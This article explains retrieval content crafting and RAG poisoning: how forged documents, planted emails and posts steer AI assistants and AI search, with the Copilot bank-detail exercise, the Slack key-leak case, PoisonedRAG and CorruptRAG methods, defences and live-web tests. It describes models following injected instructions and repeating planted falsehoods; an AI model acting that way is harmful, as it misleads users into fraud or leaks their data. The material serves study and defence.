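# Retrieval content crafting: documents written to steer AI systems that look things up

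## What retrieval content crafting is, and how it differs from prompt injection, RAG poisoning and GEO

Retrieval content crafting means writing web pages, posts, emails or files so that an AI system will retrieve them and pass their contents on to its users. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists it as technique AML.T0066. The technique works because many AI products look things up before answering instead of relying only on what a model learned in training, so whoever wrote the material they find can shape the answer.

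### How a system that looks things up arrives at an answer

AI systems that look things up usually use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the company's AI assistant which bank account to use for a supplier, Harlow Fittings (a fictional example). The assistant can search a document collection made up of old invoices, contracts and the company mailbox. A retriever scores each document by how closely it matches the clerk's question, typically by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. It passes the k best matches, called the top-k, to a language model, where k might be five. The model reads the question and those documents, then writes an answer from them.

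Nothing in this sequence checks whether a document is true. The score measures how closely a document resembles the question, and a forged invoice from Harlow Fittings resembles it about as closely as a real one. RAG systems usually treat whatever they retrieve as reliable, although a highly relevant text can be false. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "Security-Reliability Gap". A model that answers from fetched text therefore repeats its errors. It may also cite the text as its source, which makes the errors look checked.

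*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines the attack. In slightly simplified notation, D is the original collection and P is the set of documents the attacker adds. After the attack, the retriever picks its top-k documents from D ∪ P, and the model conditions its answer on them. The attacker does not tamper with the retriever or the model. For the false account number to reach the clerk, the forgery has to outscore enough genuine documents to make the top-k, and the model then has to follow it over any genuine documents retrieved with it. If four genuine invoices are retrieved with the forgery, the model is far from certain to follow the forgery.

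### The ATLAS entry

In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) defines retrieval content crafting as adversaries writing content "designed to be retrieved by user queries" to influence a system's user. MITRE adds that this abuses the user's trust in the system, and that attackers may use a language model to help write the content. The content can accompany a prompt injection or stand alone in a separate document or email. The technique requires the attacker to get the content into "the victim's database".

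MITRE created the entry on 12 March 2025. It grew out of work with the security company Zenity, which had launched its own list of attacks on generative AI in October 2024. According to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, the collaboration added eight techniques, four sub-techniques and one case study to ATLAS. The case study was an exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot that attacked a company mailbox, which probably explains why the entry's definition suits a company mailbox so well.

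ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at that stage of an operation. MITRE puts crafting under Resource Development, the tactic for building or acquiring what an attack will need later. In this scheme, crafting is preparation, and the crafted document does no harm until an AI system can retrieve it.

Each technique also carries a maturity label, a field that MITRE added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) sets out the scale:

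- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack by people with permission to look for weak points) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

ATLAS labels both retrieval content crafting (AML.T0066) and RAG poisoning as Demonstrated. It lists the writing of malicious prompts separately and already labels it Realized. The labels show what kind of evidence exists for a technique, not how often it works. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users prioritise emerging or mature threats by this label. A security team that set the filter to Realized would not see retrieval content crafting.

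### One forged document under four names

In the Harlow Fittings example, retrieval content crafting is the fraudster's work of writing a short document with a wrong account number for the firm. The fraudster words it so closely to the question a clerk would ask that a retriever will rank it high.

The document still has to reach the collection. The fraudster might email it to the company, knowing that the assistant indexes the mailbox, or put it in a shared folder. Planting it this way is RAG poisoning (AML.T0070), which MITRE defines as injecting malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes. MITRE files it under Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold, which fits because the planted document takes effect again every time a question retrieves it.

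So far the document contains only a falsehood. If the fraudster adds a line telling the model to disregard the other invoices, the document is also an indirect prompt injection (instructions to a model in material that it reads). In ATLAS, indirect prompt injection falls under Execution, the tactic that otherwise covers running malicious code.

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing or placing content so that AI-generated answers mention or cite it more often. Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the practice, tested which changes to a page made it more visible in such answers. GEO can be honest. Harlow Fittings might publish a payments page with its correct account number, in plain question-and-answer form, so that AI systems pick it up. It would be an attack if the fraudster used the same wording and the same methods of getting noticed for a page with a different account number.

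The line between GEO and crafting therefore depends on the author's intent and on whether the content is true, neither of which a retriever measures. The ATLAS definition has the same difficulty, because without the word "adversaries" and the remark about abusing trust, it would describe any good help page. Plenty of commercial content falls between GEO and crafting, such as a firm's ranking of the best suppliers that lists itself first.

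### False claims and instructions

Indirect prompt injection is the older idea. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when researchers assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. They pointed out that a model with retrieval also reads text from strangers. They argued that because retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, processing untrusted text is much like running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. An attacker could deliver the instructions by email, or put them on a public web page and promote it through ordinary search engine optimization.

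Greshake and colleagues listed "manipulated content" as a threat, including false summaries, disinformation and undisclosed advertising. Retrieval content crafting aims at much the same harms. In the 2023 attacks, a planted instruction makes the model distort what it reports, whereas a model that retrieves a crafted document can report it faithfully and still mislead the user, because the material itself is bad.

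A defence that looks for instructions will usually miss text that misleads without them. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether instruction-like content in a retrieved text conflicts with the intent of the user's question. Its developers also tested it on passages from PoisonedRAG, a laboratory attack that relies on false statements. One such passage fluently gives the wrong number of episodes for the fourth season of a television show, and contains no command for the detector to find. Fine-tuning lowered the detector's score on these passages from 14.3% to 0.7%. The developers think the training made the model better at recognising injected instructions but somewhat less likely to flag text that is merely odd.

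Giri and colleagues built a detector that does look for misinformation, but it too detected instructions more easily. Using the model Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, it reached 91% accuracy with no false alarms and caught every injected instruction. Small edits inside an otherwise sound text, such as swapping one name for another, remained hard to detect. Changing one account number in a genuine Harlow invoice is very close to that kind of edit. In a second test, with an assistant that advises on secure programming, the detector scored 92% on injected instructions to give unsafe advice (on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). It had trouble detecting contradictions and subtly weakened advice. Giri and colleagues measured only detection, not whether a model would have gone on to repeat the falsehood.

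A filter can sometimes recognise a command from the text alone, but it can recognise a wrong account number only if it has the right one from another source. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly concludes that, for filters that screen incoming text, catching the better-developed injections becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

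Another approach ignores a document's wording and looks at which questions retrieve it. *RAG Security and Privacy* cites a method that suppresses documents retrieved almost exclusively for a small set of questions. Such a filter could catch a false claim as readily as an instruction. It might also suppress a small supplier's honest payments page, which hardly anyone looks up except to pay that supplier.

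The distinction between claims and instructions is not always clear. OpenAI reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. It includes a false claim that the recipient's AI assistant is authorised to retrieve employee details, which functions as a command. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party's malicious instructions, but one of its examples is an email whose "misinformation" tricks an agent into sharing the user's bank statements.

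A workable test is what the attacker needs from the model. The attack is crafting if the model only has to accept the text as true and repeat it in answer to the user's own question, and injection if the model has to do something the user never asked for, even if the request is worded politely.

### The Copilot exercise

The case study behind the ATLAS entry used both. In August 2024, researchers at Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot adds incoming emails to a RAG database, even if the recipient never opens them. The researchers sent one email containing a prompt injection and a passage giving a company's bank details, aimed at a user who needed them for a wire transfer. When the user asked for the details, Copilot gave the attacker's account number and cited a reference that looked trustworthy.

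MITRE divides the exercise into fourteen steps, which the table groups by function.

| Steps | What happened | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The researchers learned that Copilot indexes all received email, and probed how it marks off retrieved text and which search functions it has | Preparation |
| 5 | They wrote the passage with the bank details to match a user's likely question | Crafting |
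| 6 | They worked out the instructions by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot | Preparing the injection |
| 7–9 | They sent the email, with its malicious part disguised from the recipient, and Copilot indexed it | Delivery and RAG poisoning |
| 10 | Formatting made the passage look to the model like a snippet from a real document | False RAG entry injection |
| 11–13 | The instructions made Copilot rely on this email alone and cite it in the normal style | Indirect prompt injection |
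| 14 | A user who trusted the answer would have paid the wrong account | Harm |

MITRE lists step 10 as a separate technique, AML.T0071. The attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary one, and the model treats the inner text as a separate search result. Monitoring tools detect only the ordinary document, and an administrator cannot delete the fake one directly. MITRE also lists the delivery by email, under *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*. According to that entry, a planted prompt can remain on a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

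By this count, crafting was only one of fourteen steps, but it was essential because the passage was meant to get the email retrieved and supplied the false number. The exercise doesn't show how well crafting would have worked alone, because the injection told Copilot to disregard every other source, so the crafted passage never had to compete with a genuine invoice. No one lost money. MITRE classes the case as an exercise and describes the financial harm as something that could happen, while Zenity Labs describes the fraudulent transfer as if it had gone through. Microsoft said at the time that it was investigating and continuously improving its protections.

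A second ATLAS case study applies the term even more broadly. Also in August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor posted a message in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack, whose AI assistant indexes such channels. The message opened with a short label matching what a user would type to find a particular API key, a password that one program uses with another. The rest was an injection that leaked the user's real key through a link. MITRE counts the label as retrieval content crafting, although it asserts nothing false. The term therefore covers text that only helps get a message retrieved, as well as misleading content. In both cases, the attack also relied heavily on an injection.

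### Whose database?

The definition fits AI search worst, and that is where most people now encounter the problem. AI search means consumer products, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, that search the open web and answer in prose with sources. The person who receives the wrong answer has no database for anyone to break into. A search company owns the index, and a crawler adds the page to it in the same way it adds millions of honest pages.

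MITRE names two routes into the victim's database: unauthorised access, and abuse of the mechanisms by which RAG systems take in documents. Publishing a web page is not unauthorised access, and it abuses those mechanisms only if ordinary crawling counts as abuse. The entry for RAG poisoning is broader, since it mentions any "location the RAG indexes", which can include a public website. The related technique *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is again narrower, referring to content on "a victim's system". The narrowness is a little odd, given that Greshake and colleagues had described poisoned public pages two years before MITRE wrote the entry.

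"The victim's database" is best read as any collection that the victim's AI system searches, including the web. But a company's own collection and the web need different defences. A company can control who adds documents to its collection, and it can stop its assistant from treating a stranger's email as a source for payment details. Because no one can control who publishes on the web, the operator of an AI search product can only choose which pages to rank highly and how much to trust them. An attacker on the web has to outrank every other page on the subject, which is easy when there are very few.

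## Laboratory experiments on fixed document collections

In most laboratory studies, researchers add the crafted text to a document collection themselves, then ask questions and count how often the answers change. These studies therefore don't test how hard it is to get the text indexed. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that most later experiments follow or try to improve on.

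### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The attacker chooses a question q and a wrong answer a, then adds a set P of planted texts to the collection D. Each planted text p has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that p is among the top-k texts for the question:

p ∈ Top-k(q, D ∪ P)

The generation condition is that the model gives the wrong answer when p is the only text it has:

LLM(q, {p}) = a

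The attacker wants the model to answer a when it reads p alongside whatever else the retriever returns. But the attacker can't see the collection, so the second condition tests p alone, on the reasoning that a text that produces the target answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

The two conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very well with the retriever but assert nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts joined end to end. The first, s, gets the text retrieved. The second, i, is a false statement of about 30 words, written by a language model and rewritten until it produces the wrong answer, which took no more than two or three tries on average.

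An attacker without access to the retriever simply uses the question itself as s, since nothing resembles a question more closely. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can search for the wording that scores highest:

s = argmax over s′ of Sim(f_Q(q), f_T(s′ ⊕ i))

Here f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into vectors, and Sim measures how close the vectors are. The search tends to produce strings of unrelated words that no person would write.

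Zou and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from each of three standard sets, with five planted texts per question, k = 5, and Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model.

| Question set | Texts in the collection | Success without retriever access | Success with retriever access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google queries, Wikipedia texts) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several texts) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
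| MS MARCO (Bing queries, web texts) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

Access to the retriever didn't help, because the plain question already worked well. The simpler version still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions with a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so the collection's size offered little protection.

Testing the parts separately shows that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, the question alone was always retrieved but changed only 3% of answers. The false statement alone succeeded 69% of the time on that dataset and 100% on HotpotQA, so an ordinary false passage on the right subject can often succeed without a retrieval trick.

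The scoring was a little generous because an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One planted text credited John Williams with the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this but added that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it, and the attack still counted as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

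### Five planted texts against one

With five planted texts and k = 5, the attacker can supply everything the model reads. The clerk's question about Harlow Fittings can serve as an example again, with invented similarity scores. The collection holds five genuine invoices, A to E, which score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.70.

| Place in the top 5 | One forgery planted | Five forgeries planted |
|---|---|---|
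| 1 | Forgery, 0.93 | Forgery, 0.93 |
| 2 | Invoice A, 0.82 | Forgery, 0.91 |
| 3 | Invoice B, 0.79 | Forgery, 0.90 |
| 4 | Invoice C, 0.77 | Forgery, 0.88 |
| 5 | Invoice D, 0.74 | Forgery, 0.86 |
| Left out | Invoice E | Invoices A to E |

A single forgery is retrieved if it scores above 0.70, the fifth-best genuine score, but it must then outweigh four genuine invoices that agree with each other. To exclude every genuine invoice, so that the model never receives the right account number, five forgeries must all score above 0.82, the highest genuine score.

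Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. On Natural Questions, the version of the attack without retriever access succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 84% with three and 100% with five. Results were similar on the other two question sets.

A planted text succeeded 48% of the time against four honest texts, but honest texts are not always relevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most of 50 Natural Questions queries, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. A lone planted text in these experiments was therefore often contradicted by only one or two others. It would probably succeed less often if all four contradicted it, as when a forged invoice is retrieved alongside four genuine ones.

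One defence is to retrieve more texts, so that the planted ones are a minority. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question, of which about 10% were planted, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. When they let the attacker plant more texts in response, the rate rose again. Rewording the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matches the copy in the planted texts, lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the model that wrote the planted texts had worded each false statement differently.

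### Attacks with a single text

Planting five texts for every question is conspicuous and may be impractical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one. In that text, the attacker names the correct answer, claims that it is out of date, and gives a false answer as the current one. This gives the system a reason to discount the genuine texts retrieved with it. In the Harlow example, the forgery would be a notice that the firm had changed banks. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

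CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across the same three question sets and four OpenAI models. The version of PoisonedRAG without retriever access succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one text. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate.

This is still crafting by the previous section's test, because the text makes a claim about other documents and contains no instructions. That helps it get past filters. A language model asked to screen retrieved texts caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. Adding correct texts to the collection cut the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 80% and 81% of the time.

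Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, used a story to support the claim that an answer had been updated. Their single planted document states the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of authorities. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions with four small open models. It matched or beat the best rival attack in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by up to 11 percentage points.

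These figures need a large discount because Lu and colleagues did not index the full collections. For Natural Questions they indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted documents, one per question, so nearly half of the collection was planted. For HotpotQA, a third was planted. MS MARCO was the most realistic of the three, with 9,139 genuine passages, and had the lowest success rates, at 61% to 63%. Planted documents reached the top five for only 66% of those questions, so retrieval seems to have been the main obstacle. In a separate run on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than that of one version of CorruptRAG. Each result comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

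CorruptRAG's success rate was much lower in this study than in its original paper, ranging from 28% to 77% depending on the version, model and question set. The two studies used different models and collections, which is a good reason not to compare success rates across papers.

### When correct texts compete

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences on the same five question sets. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, and the rest are meant to make the system refuse to answer. The researchers also made two larger versions of each collection, one with five correct texts added for every attacked question and one with 30.

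The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering. In these tests, the attacks all planted several texts per question, although CorruptRAG was designed to plant only one.

| Condition | PoisonedRAG (no retriever access) | CorruptRAG (fixed template) | CorruptRAG (reworded by a model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62% | 89% | 88% |
| 5 correct texts added per question | 11% | 14% | 50% |
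| 30 correct texts added per question | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 90% | 89% |
| Separate answers, then combined (RobustRAG) | 31% | 25% | 26% |
| Filtering by cluster (TrustRAG) | 5% | 3% | 4% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate was 62% when Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran the original code, far below the original 97%. Much of the gap comes from the model that wrote the planted texts. With GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, success rose to 84%. The researchers estimated that the attack on Natural Questions cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, which a determined attacker could easily afford.

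The planted texts succeeded less often on the expanded collections because they had to compete with more good texts. In the original Natural Questions collection, most queries retrieved only one text with the correct answer, which left room for planted ones. The larger expansion added 3,000 texts to 2.7 million, about 0.1%, and nearly eliminated PoisonedRAG's success. A question's protection depends on how many good texts address it directly, and the total size of the collection hardly matters.

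Zhang, Xin and colleagues call this passive protection, but they wrote correct texts for exactly the questions under attack and put the question at the start of each one, as PoisonedRAG does to get its texts retrieved. A real defender would have to guess which questions an attacker will choose. A company could reasonably guess that attackers will target questions about its payment details, and publish a clear page on them.

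### Filtering, and answering from each text separately

The simplest filters flag unusual text. Some discard any text whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is according to a language model, exceeds a threshold. Such filters barely affected the attacks in the table, because a language model wrote the false statements and they read normally. A filter for abnormally large text vectors did no better.

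TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by similarity, discards suspicious groups, and has the model answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge. It had by far the lowest attack success rate of the defences in the table, but it often discarded all five texts, even when all five were genuine. Under the PoisonedRAG attack it answered 68% of Natural Questions queries correctly, compared with 82% for an undefended system under no attack, and in many other tests the loss was above 20%. Falling back on the model's own knowledge works tolerably for trivia but can't work for a supplier's account number, which the model never learned.

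RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately, then combines the answers using the keywords they contain. This should work against an attack like CorruptRAG, in which a planted text discredits the others, because the model reads each text alone. If four of five texts are genuine and relevant, their answers should also outnumber the planted one. The benchmark was a harder test because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate and cut CorruptRAG's by more than two thirds, but accuracy was poor, at 43% under PoisonedRAG.

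Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested these defences against published attacks. They did not adapt the attacks to get past particular defences, for instance by varying the planted texts so they no longer form a cluster. The low figures for TrustRAG therefore apply to attackers who don't know it is in use.

In real use, the attacks' success may also depend on the answering model and the length of the conversation. Of the ten answering models in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks markedly better than the rest. The attacks were also weaker in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier dialogue. The rewritten question is a poorer match for a planted text tuned to one exact wording.

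### Rewriting pages that the model already reads

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, rewrote web pages and measured how prominently they featured in generated answers. Adding citations, quotations and statistics significantly increased the pages' visibility, and the best methods raised it by up to 40%. This outcome is weaker than in the poisoning experiments, because a page can become more prominent without changing what the answer says.

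*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) points out that in the GEO-Bench test set, the rewritten page goes straight into the model's input beside a fixed set of competing sources. The retriever therefore cannot drop it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for comparing GEO methods, because it isolates the effect of the wording. In PoisonedRAG's terms, these experiments assume the retrieval condition is met.

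In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) restored the missing stages by building a search system over 171,003 web documents, with a retriever, a reranker (a second model that reorders the retriever's results) and GPT-5-mini to write the answers. For each query, they picked a page that had already reached the answering model, rewrote it without reference to the query, returned it to the index and ran the search again.

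On average over ten methods, rewriting the body text lowered the share of pages in the retriever's top 20 from 58% to 53%, and 16% of pages no longer reached the answering model. The citation rate fell from 50% to 47%. The default retriever scores pages by the words they share with the query, and some methods had replaced common words with rare ones, in one case "sleeping" with "somnolence". With a retriever that compares meaning, the top-20 share fell only from 68% to 66%.

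The design also biases the result against rewriting. Every page began among the ten that the model reads, so the experiment could not count pages that rewriting would have lifted into the ten, only those that stayed or dropped out. When Kim and colleagues tailored the rewriting to each stage, including titles, descriptions and headings, citations rose to 58%. An attacker targeting one known question has a further advantage over these rewriters, because the attacker can put the question itself in the text.

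Malicious GEO is hard to defend against because the rewritten page may be entirely accurate. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) addressed this case in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* with a defence called GEO Defender. It trains a reranker to place original pages above their rewritten versions, and gives the answering model written guidelines drawn from earlier successes and failures. In the tests, one of ten candidate pages had been rewritten, and an attack counted as successful if the answer used that page as a source.

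The defence cut average attack success from 50.3% to 6.2% across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A perplexity filter left it at 50.0%, and a fixed warning in the prompt left it at 47.0%. The defended systems used honest sources at 94% of the level measured without an attack. The defence remained effective against four of the seven rewriting methods that were new to it, though none had been designed to evade it.

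A target of 6.2% may be too low. An ordinary page among ten candidates would also be cited some of the time, and the rewritten page has the same facts as the original, so pushing it down that far may penalize it for its style. Pages from an honest firm that used the same rewriting tools would presumably be demoted too.

### Write access or guaranteed retrieval

The poisoning experiments assume that an attacker can write to the index, since the researchers add the planted texts themselves. They usually also assume that the attacker knows the exact question. Zou and colleagues defend the assumption of write access by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular system would grant such access. Write access is a realistic assumption for a company assistant that indexes incoming email, as Copilot did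 in the Zenity exercise.

The standard GEO experiments start with pages that have already been retrieved and measure only how much the model uses them. Even SAGEO Arena, which tests whether a page keeps its place in the search results, starts with pages that already had one. A new page on the open web has no such place and may not be retrieved at all.

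## Experiments on AI search and the live web

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false page for his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first, and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain wrote in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick was easy enough for a child.

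The test shows that a new page can get into AI search, which most laboratory experiments assume, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google records almost no searches on the subject, which makes it easy to dominate. The test also doesn't show whether Claude judged the page unreliable or never found it. In 2026, three research teams ran larger tests, two on the live web and one with altered search results.

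### One page in each data void

A data void is a search topic on which little or no reliable content exists. The idea comes from research on ordinary search engines, where someone who coins a phrase and persuades people to search for it can supply most of the results they find. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi tested the same trick on AI search. They invented 56 topics, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

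Some topics attached a false detail to a real event, such as a claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Others used a coined term ("algorithmic sanctuary zones"), an obsolete term with a new meaning, an odd name for something familiar, or a conspiracy theory. Each page contained markers, which were invented names, phrases or numbers that the researchers could trace if they reappeared in an answer. The researchers asked about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected all 504 responses 25 days after the pages went up.

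An attempt counted as a success if the response linked to the page or repeated its content. By that standard, 31% of attempts succeeded, and the choice of host affected the success rate most.

| Where the page was hosted | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High visibility: a domain over six years old that Google indexes automatically | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| Medium visibility: a new GitHub Pages site, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% |
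| Low visibility: a new GitHub Pages site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the success rate was 42.3%. Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between the three products on average, but Gemini repeated pages on the old domain twice as often as ChatGPT did, and pages on the new sites a third as often. Their statistical model had no term for this interaction between product and site.

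Asking sceptically didn't reliably keep the page out of the answer, but it made a warning more likely. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page's content, 26.8% included some caution, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim. For sceptical questions, the share was 54% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. The 31% figure counts responses with warnings as successes. Without those responses, the rate is 22% (109 of 504).

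These rates apply to people who already know the attacker's invented term or claim, because every question contained it. In the paper's example, a parent who has heard of a fictional supplement called Ulvexa asks whether it is safe for a child. The study did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where a page about Ulvexa would face far more competition.

Results also varied widely by topic. A claim about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine responses, while a claim that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside appeared in none, although both pages were on the old domain. False details about recent events did best overall and conspiracy theories did worst.

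### Page features that go with retrieval and citation

Before writing their pages, Guerra and colleagues looked for features that might help a page get noticed. They asked ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions that require web search. They compared the relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages that it missed, and the pages it cited with those it retrieved but did not cite. They used a regression to estimate the effects of 15 features at once. The table gives odds ratios for eight of them. A ratio of 2 means that the feature was associated with twice the odds of retrieval or citation, and 0.5 means half the odds, with the other features held constant.

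| Feature | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References to outside sources | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | no clear effect |
| Summary near the top | no clear effect | 1.32 |
| Plain-language explanations | no clear effect | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | no clear effect |

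The results for statistics and references fit what Aggarwal and colleagues found by rewriting pages. But these are correlations from one product and an unusual set of questions. I would be surprised if good prose itself harmed a page. BrowseComp questions may lead to match reports and tables more often than to essays.

The researchers then built the first five features in the table into 46 of their 56 pages and left them out of the other ten. They detected no difference in success between the two groups, and could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. This is probably because a page in a data void has little competition, so its wording matters much less than whether a search engine has indexed it.

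### Posting on sites that AI search already cites

An attacker doesn't need their own website, because many of the sites that AI search cites let anyone post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University studied this route in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They asked ten AI search products, four English-language and six Chinese-language, 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations, the lowest share of any product, and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin, the highest. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to one publishing platform, Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns.

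The researchers next tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the frequently cited sites. Both steps were easy or moderately easy on 15 of them, and most sites took minutes to review a post. Reddit was among the harder sites because new accounts must earn points from other users before they can post freely, and moderators delete many posts.

The main experiment used 27 articles, with one article on each of three topics published on each of nine sites. The topics were an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Eight of the ten products cited an article on the invented protocol within seven days.

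That figure counts products that cited an article at least once. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. Liu and colleagues also report higher rates that count only a product's responses from the day it first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Products that cited an article | Responses citing an article, from first citation on | Responses repeating a marker, from first citation on |
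|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The result for the real debate is weaker than the 18.8% suggests. That figure represents 16 responses, which would be about 5% of the week's responses on that topic if the 1,004 were spread evenly across topics, and only three responses repeated a marker. A question that many people have written about seems much harder to influence than one nobody has heard of, but the topics also differ in other ways, so existing coverage may not be the whole explanation. The keyboard result shows that an AI search product can cite a page without repeating its distinctive claims.

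To test whether the success with the protocol was a fluke, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a soymilk stall, a television show and a theme park, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics got into at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the products apparently misread. Over a week, 32.4% of 2,100 responses cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker, though DeepSeek cited no posts on any of the ten topics. This is good evidence that the method works repeatedly on invented subjects, but not that it works on subjects with existing coverage.

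More posts brought more citations, with diminishing returns. One post on the Chinese site Sohu drew 24 citations and 20 posts drew 128, although each number of posts was tested on a different invented product. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after eleven days, but ByteDance's Doubao kept citing the ones on the invented protocol over the next four days.

They also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a fictional medical-imaging technique on Chinese sites. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. The test covered one purchase, one invented subject and one AI product that cited it, so it gives no success rate. A customer with a real product would also have to compete with other firms' pages.

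### Why one new website worked and another failed

The two studies seem to disagree about new websites. In Abu Dhabi, pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29% of responses. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test on five little-visited travel destinations. For each, they put one article on a site that AI search often cites and a matching one on a site it rarely or never cites. The often-cited site always appeared in an answer first. A self-hosted WordPress site performed worst, and even 40 posts on it drew no citation within a week.

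The topics explain part of the difference. The destinations are real places, so the WordPress posts had at least some competition, while the Abu Dhabi pages were usually the only ones on their subject.

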